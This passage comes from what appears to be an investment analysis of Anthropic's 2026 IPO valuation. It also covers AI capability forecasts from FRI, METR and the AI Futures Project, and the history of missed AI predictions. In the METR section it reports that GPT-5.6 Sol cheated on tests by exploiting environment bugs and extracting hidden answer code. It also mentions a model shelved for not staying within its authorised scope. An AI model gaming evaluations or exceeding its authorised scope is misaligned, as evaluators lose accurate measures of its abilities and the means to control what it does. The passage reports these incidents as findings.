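PitchBook's own reverse valuation, made before the prospectus appeared, found that Anthropic would need gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. That is about the same revenue as in the calculation above, but needed a year earlier and for a price about a third lower. If PitchBook's assumptions are closer to the truth, 44% growth would not be enough.

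### How much today's products could supply

Anthropic has room to sell more of its current products. In McKinsey's survey, few organisations were scaling agents in any given business function. Among Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year, the share using both its developer platform and at least one of its applications rose from about 30% to more than 50% in nine months. That increase did not require a new kind of AI, though better models probably helped.

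Nobody knows how fast sales would grow if the products stayed roughly as they are, but an investor can guess and calculate how much of the price that growth would justify. Suppose sales grow 40% in the first year, then 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Revenue would reach about $187 billion in the fifth year. With the same margin, multiple and required return as before, the business would be worth about $660 billion today, or 44% of the $1.5 trillion price. The buyer is paying the other $840 billion for something more, such as new capabilities or faster adoption.

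This split depends heavily on sales growth in the first year. If sales doubled in that year and then slowed on the same schedule, the present value would be about $950 billion, or 63% of the price. Doubling is plausible for a company whose revenue rose 47% in its latest quarter.

Existing products are also hard to separate from new capability. Programmers can switch to a rival's coding agent, so Anthropic has to keep improving its models to keep its current revenue. Part of its spending on future models therefore supports today's products, and an investor who left that part out would overstate what those products earn.

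According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus centres on "closing the loop", or using AI to help build its successors, rather than on selling more of its current products, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, which is some evidence that the process has begun. But the amount of code Claude writes could rise a lot without better models arriving any sooner. An investor who thinks the loop will not close can still value the coding business, but should use something like the fading growth rates above, and would then find $83 a share expensive.

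### Whether revenue can repay the spending

In *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), David Cahn estimated how much yearly revenue the whole AI industry would need to justify its spending. He doubled the expected yearly sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to cover the other costs of data centres. He then doubled the result again, on the assumption that companies selling AI services would need a 50% gross margin. This gave $600 billion, and he estimated that the industry was about $500 billion short.

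That estimate is now out of date, but Anthropic's accounts allow a similar test of one company with 2026 figures. Under Cahn's second assumption, a seller should take in $2 for every dollar it spends on compute. Anthropic took in 63 cents in 2025, $2.06 in the second quarter of 2026 and about $1.70 in the third. These ratios somewhat understate the return on its current products, because its compute bill includes training models it has yet to sell.

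Cahn's margin, $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, looks harder for Anthropic to reach over the next few years. Its $452 billion of compute commitments through the end of 2030 would require about $900 billion of revenue over the same period. If sales grew at 44% a year, the rate implied by the reverse valuation, they would total only about $725 billion. Anthropic could therefore grow fast enough to justify its share price and still miss Cahn's margin, unless it cancelled some contracts or rented out spare capacity.

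Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubts the growth will come at all. He sees no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet one set of projections. thezvi, who quotes the remark, calls the projections modest in many ways and offers to bet on them with anyone who thinks they are impossible. Marcus's remark includes no estimate of what Anthropic will earn instead, so it is hard to test against a share price.

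Bulls point to how cheaply Anthropic has grown. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used less than $10 billion. Its compute cost fell from $2.00 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 cents in the first half of 2026. Bulls can treat the third-quarter rise as temporary, because Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If that $5 billion of compute had cost 40% less, for example, the third quarter's compute cost would have been about 47 cents per dollar of revenue, slightly less than in the second quarter.

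Growth so far supports the bulls, but investors can infer little about future cash use from the low use to date, because Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 are more than seven times the cash it had used by June. The strongest evidence for the bulls would be a few quarters in which the long-term contracts took over and the compute cost per dollar of revenue fell again, despite further price cuts.

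One company's success would not answer Cahn's question for the whole industry either, because he is asking how much the final customers pay. Much of what Anthropic spends on compute becomes revenue for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it, so adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to Anthropic's counts some money twice.

OpenAI's reported figures are on a similar scale, but investors have less reason to rely on them. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported that OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year (relayed in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment, and the figures are unaudited. Anthropic's quarterly figures are also unaudited, but it published them in a prospectus, where it is legally liable for misleading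 investors. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25 times its reported annualised revenue. The two companies may also count revenue differently. Anthropic treats the fees it pays to resellers as a cost, and a company that deducted them from revenue would report lower revenue from the same sales.

### A mixed reception

In early October, before Anthropic's listing, would-be buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances. After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November, the valuations under discussion fell to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to sell its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78.

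On the first day of trading, 19 November, the shares briefly reached $115. The broader market fell that day, with the Nasdaq composite down 2.3%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes investors who doubted that the industry's spending would pay off soon. Renos Savvides of the investment manager Neuberger called the offering a success but said it was not yet clear what it meant for other AI shares.

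Some investors bought Anthropic shares without making a forecast. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX said some may have bought only because they didn't want to miss a rare chance to own a leading AI company, according to bdnews24's *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds, which buy shares because they belong to an index, would take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

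By the fourth day of trading the shares had closed below $83. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) reports that they then rose for four days, to $110.76 on 1 December. At that price the company was worth about $1.45 trillion on its outstanding shares and $2 trillion fully diluted. With the other assumptions unchanged, a buyer now needed annual revenue to reach about $562 billion in five years, which meant growth of 53% a year instead of 44%. Anthropic had published no new quarterly accounts in the meantime.

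Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, had already estimated what an investor might earn by buying Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation. They assumed that after one more year, Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew its revenue in its best decade after reaching $60 billion. If Anthropic's revenue in the coming year was about $82 billion, the investor would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If it was about $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Anthropic's revenue run-rate was $81 billion in October, so it would end up near the low case only if its sales almost stopped growing.

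## Forecasting when a capability will arrive

If Anthropic's current products can support only part of its share price, the rest depends on what AI will be able to do later. To judge that part, an investor needs a forecast of a precisely defined event. The forecaster must specify the capability, how often the system has to succeed, and whether the predicted date is for the first demonstration, the release to customers or wide use.

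A lab can build a model long before the public can use it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A forecast that OpenAI would build the model by September was right, even though a forecast of public release in October was wrong. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

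An investor who cares about sales usually needs to forecast when a model will be released, since a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly. But a company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so an investor who expects AI to speed up AI development needs to forecast when the model will first work. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026, Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI).

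### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, runs a monthly panel survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of when AGI will arrive, from a round held between 20 April and 11 May.

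FRI's demanding definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert's date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

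The definition suits an investor because it includes a price and requires a product. However, FRI's wording is inconsistent. In a footnote to the same post, FRI describes AGI as AI that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

FRI asks what the panel will agree on, which avoids having to test a system in every occupation, but panellists then have to predict each other's opinions as well as the technology. In 2025, FRI used a related format, asking what share of the panel would eventually pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, and at first treated the answers as probabilities. This was a mistake, because expecting 30% of the panel to pick "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. FRI corrected the error after readers pointed it out, according to comments on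 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Small differences in wording can also move a date by decades. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks about two milestones:

- High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour is the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people.

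In the group's 2023 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, assuming that science continued without disruption. Their dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the 69-year gap between the 50% dates is hard to justify. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of trust, legal responsibility and human contact, which they forget when they think about tasks.

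AI Impacts also asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. Someone with a settled timeline would give matching answers to both questions, so a difference between the two groups would suggest that the form of the question had influenced the answers.

The survey is better evidence about wording than about dates, because the researchers answered it before reasoning models and coding agents existed. FRI's answers are much more recent, but they predate the evidence of faster progress at Anthropic that led several forecasters to change their minds in November.

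Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous survey gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, two decades earlier than FRI's experts. Those participants volunteered, and people who volunteer to forecast AI probably expect more from it than most people do. Experts can allow for obstacles that no chart measures, such as regulation or customers' reluctance, but an investor often can't tell which of these a median already includes.

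### Extending a trend

The best-known trend is METR's, which tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

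An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually finishes faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would not help a customer whose jobs were all of the kind it always failed.

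*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster lately, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, but it corrected an error in its measurements that March.

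Suppose an investor wants to know when an AI agent will have an even chance of completing a job that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person that long. A working month is 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.8 times.

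| Doubling time | Time needed | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 months | spring 2028 |
| 4 months | 15 months | spring 2027 |
| 89 days | 11 months | early 2027 |

The starting point is about as uncertain as the rate of growth. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 20 months to reach 160 hours from a true horizon of 5 hours, but only about 5 months from 66. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

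METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used to test these models. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A working month is ten times longer, so the calculation above extrapolates far beyond the range METR could check.

Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, and METR (2026) said the result depended heavily on how it detected and handled cheating. The Decoder reports that METR considered none of the figures reliable.

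Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its peers. METR accepts part of this, saying that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier ones. Its human testers also start each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, so they are probably slower than an employee who knows the project.

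METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The horizon trend is therefore better evidence about coding agents than about AGI as FRI defines it, which would have to exercise judgement in nearly every office job.

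Extrapolation still has the great advantage that anyone can repeat the calculation with a different starting point or growth rate. METR tested other curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line. It has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

### Sequoia's day-long agent

In their January 2026 essay declaring that AGI had arrived, Grady and Huang used METR's trend, in which the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. They expected agents to "work reliably" by 2028 on jobs that take a human expert a day, by 2034 on year-long jobs, and by 2037 on century-long ones. The 2028 date is consistent with their estimate that agents could already work reliably for about 30 minutes. Four doublings turn that into eight hours and take 28 months, which gives May 2028.

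A month after the essay appeared, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at 50% success, so Sequoia Capital's date was much too late by that measure. At 80% success, the date was probably somewhat late. In May 2026 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. That gap would close in late 2026 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven.

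FRI's panel was more cautious about the same milestone. Its median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. The panel had answered most of its questions before METR added the Mythos result.

Most employers would not consider an agent reliable if it fails one time in five. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

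If Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a logistic curve like METR's, drawn through those points on a logarithmic scale of task length, gives rough horizons of 30 minutes at 95% and four minutes at 99%. The true values could be quite different, since METR gave the 16 hours only as a minimum. If "reliably" means 95%, though, Mythos Preview's horizon was about what Grady and Huang gave for agents in January. Four more doublings would take until the summer of 2027 at the faster pace and the summer of 2028 at the slower one, close to the date they gave.

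Results from real work are weaker. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 13% in March. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 3.6-fold in those seven months, and an 80% success rate would require another 7.4-fold rise. At the same pace, agents would reach 80% around September 2027. But two measurements are weak evidence of a trend. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs models, across tasks of all lengths.

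Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the companies' own data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for an employee.

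An investor could therefore keep 2028 as a reasonable date for dependable day-long work on well-specified coding tasks. There is too little evidence to support that date for other office work.

### Building a model

Modellers break the path to a capability into parts, estimate each one and calculate a date. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has published several such forecasts in 2026. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so valuable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

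The group first predicted this date from METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains why they came to distrust that method. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagree about whether the horizon's growth will accelerate. The three therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

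Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives around May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait would more than double, to spring 2030.

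The inputs are hard to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the two surveys covered different groups. The AI Futures Project allowed for some of these problems by assuming a lower current uplift and a longer doubling time.

The revenue method links a leading developer's annualised revenue to its models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which was gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow from that rate of about tenfold a year, so they used median estimates of fivefold to sevenfold. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it built an automated coder.

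Suppose the answer is $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue run-rate was $81 billion in October 2026, so it would have to grow about twelvefold, which would take 17 months if it grew sixfold each year. Four quarters of growth at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of 47% would multiply revenue by only 4.7, slightly below the range the forecasters used.

Revenue is easy to observe and shows what customers think AI is worth. But it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers, none of which measures capability. A capability forecast based on revenue also can't serve as independent evidence about future revenue. An investor who raises a sales estimate because such a forecast predicts an early automated coder may be counting the same sales growth twice.

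All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The model's strength is that a sceptic can change one of those inputs and see how far the date moves.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, made a larger change to the group's forecasts for a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August,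 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

They changed their minds because of METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, though it thought the true figure could be anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

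Outsiders can't check that evidence, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. An investor should take the possibility seriously without treating 2027 as settled.

### From medians to yearly probabilities

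To use FRI's forecast, an investor has to combine its two parts. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so an investor who read the forecast as even odds of AGI by 2050 would be about seven years too early.

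The 40% is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, three experts might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. Their chances that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 at all, might be 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The two medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the median of the three experts' overall chances for 2050 depends on which expert gave which answers.

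| Conditional chance by 2050 from the 95%, 80% and 30% experts | Each expert's overall chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 90% | 48%, 16%, 27% | 27% |
| 50%, 90%, 20% | 48%, 72%, 6% | 48% |

The published medians would be identical in both cases. FRI could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's own answers before taking the median. The error could matter because the panel's experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all questions in the early rounds, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

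The AI Futures forecasts are instead conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. In August, Halstead put the chance of the automated coder arriving at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90%. If an investor sees a 40% chance of a serious slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the 2030 figure to 20%, the overall probability for 2030 is 0.6 × 60% plus 0.4 × 20%, or 44%.

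The table below compares the forecasts without that adjustment. Figures marked ≈ assume the probability rises in a straight line between published points, starting from zero in 2026 for FRI's panel. A dash means the published figures don't support an estimate. Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they describe different capabilities. The relevant row for an investor is the one that matches what a company has to build, and the relevant column is the date by which the investor needs the money back.

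| Capability | Source | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows development | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | over 50% | – | – | – | – |
| Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Halstead, for the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | – | 60% | 80% | – | – |
| AGI on sale, by FRI's definition | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | ≈2% | ≈6% | ≈14% | ≈22% | 40% |
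| AI better and cheaper at every task | AI Impacts, answers from 2023 | 10% | ≈16% | ≈26% | ≈36% | over 50% |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | AI Impacts, answers from 2023 | under 10% | under 10% | under 10% | ≈12% | ≈17% |

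## Correcting a forecast for AI's past misses

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI for about 70 years, and the early dates have passed without it, so investors have some reason to push back the dates in the forecasts above. How far they should push them back depends on how inaccurate past predictions were, and some of the best-known stories about those misses are exaggerated.

### What the first researchers promised

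In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. An IBM computer beat the world champion in 1997, 40 years after his prediction. Simon also expected machines to handle the full range of problems that people do "in a visible future", but gave no date. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced both predictions and many other early ones to their original sources.

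In his most quoted prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as work in rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service. A person can keep a job that a machine could also do if the machine is worth more elsewhere. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment, but his claim about what machines could do still proved wrong by 1980.

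Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That prediction was wrong, but it is doubtful that he made a bolder one often attributed to him. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article misspelled the name of the robot it described and called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

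The British mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts show how a predicted date can slip. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an explosive advance in machine intelligence, and in 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994. By then the wait he expected had grown from 20 years to 24, though he wasn't describing quite the same machine each time.

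Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group's forecast has not yet been proven wrong. Some respondents may have become cautious only after seeing the early predictions fail.

### What governments stopped funding

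In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI in Britain. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of that report. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time.

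Some histories call this the first "AI winter", but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He wrote that the cuts hurt basic research while the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. The two accounts are compatible if money moved from research on general intelligence to programs for particular jobs. Muehlhauser did not study funding levels systematically, so his review can't show how deep the cuts went.

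A loss of funding is weak evidence about whether a technology will eventually work. The 1966 committee was right about the near future of machine translation, and a backer who needed results within ten years would have been wise to listen. But anyone who concluded that machines would never translate well would have been wrong. By 2014 computers could translate most passages at least understandably, as Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) noted in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

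### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The AI boom of the 1980s began with working products called expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists to one narrow problem. The first commercial success, R1, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved an estimated $10 million a year. Russell and Norvig, who give these figures, write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

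The savings went to the companies using the systems. An investor in a company that sold the systems would have profited only if that company could charge customers for a good part of what they saved.

Governments were funding more ambitious work. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The American and Japanese programmes also covered chip design and other work besides AI.

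Japan's ten-year project ended without computers that matched human intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the tasks AI's founders proposed for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

R1 was a narrow product, so an investor in 1985 could have valued it by the money it saved, without taking a view on the Fifth Generation.

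AI researchers saw trouble coming and introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where Drew McDermott said he worried that high expectations would end in disaster. Minsky and Roger Schank told Fortune that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. Their criticism was a good reason to doubt that the method would lead to general intelligence, but not to switch off a system that was saving a company money.

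### Driverless cars

In the 2010s, executives made similar promises about cars. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists three that did not come true on time. Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, promised self-driving cars by the end of the decade. Mark Fields of Ford promised cars without pedals on the streets by 2021, and John Zimmer of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

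But Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By 2025 it was also selling rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. A forecast that driverless cars would carry paying passengers by the end of 2020 was right, but an investor who acted on it by buying Ford shares would have backed the wrong company. Zimmer's prediction also required millions of people to give up their cars, which better software alone could not achieve.

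Cars that can drive themselves wherever a person could did not arrive when forecast, but narrower products have brought in revenue. Waymo sells taxi rides within the areas it covers, and carmakers earned money from simpler features such as automatic braking and lane-keeping. A working service can still lose money for years, so an investor in Waymo must judge whether revenue from rides will repay the cost of developing the cars.

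### What the studies found

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, because famous examples can't show how accurate forecasts usually are. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, and by the paper's count, 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction.

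One explanation for the clustering is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound important and far enough away that nobody can prove the forecast wrong during their career. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't establish anyone's motives. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

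An investor learns very little from a predicted date that always stays 20 years away. It helps to check what the same forecaster said five years earlier and ask what evidence changed the date.

The paper's other well-known finding was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An expert who had used a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

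Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong divided an edited version of the data by the forecasters' backgrounds:

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do look different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People working on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. The correction doesn't show that experts were more accurate, since most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the mistaken finding in their 2014 paper.

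Other results from the 2012 paper still hold after the correction. Predictions made at about the same time often differed by 50 years, so most of them had to be far off. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that we should expect poor forecasts because experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone predicting human-level AI may wait decades.

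### How often AI has been overhyped

Muehlhauser, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought history only partly supported the popular view that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and failed. He put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. The forecasts he examined included only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

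If he is right, the 20th century has one clear case of leading researchers expecting general AI too soon, not several. The Fifth Generation project fits his account less well, because it was meant to produce more than narrow business software.

He also found that 46 of the 65 published forecasts he classified came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who talk to each other tend to share assumptions, so these 65 forecasts provide much less evidence than 65 independent ones would.

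Muehlhauser described his research as short and unsystematic, and it doesn't cover predictions made since 2016. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the grader judged mostly false. Another forecaster, Victor Taelin, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would have AGI by the end of that year, and it didn't. General AI has therefore had a second round of missed dates, but two bold public predictions don't show what most researchers expected.

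### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

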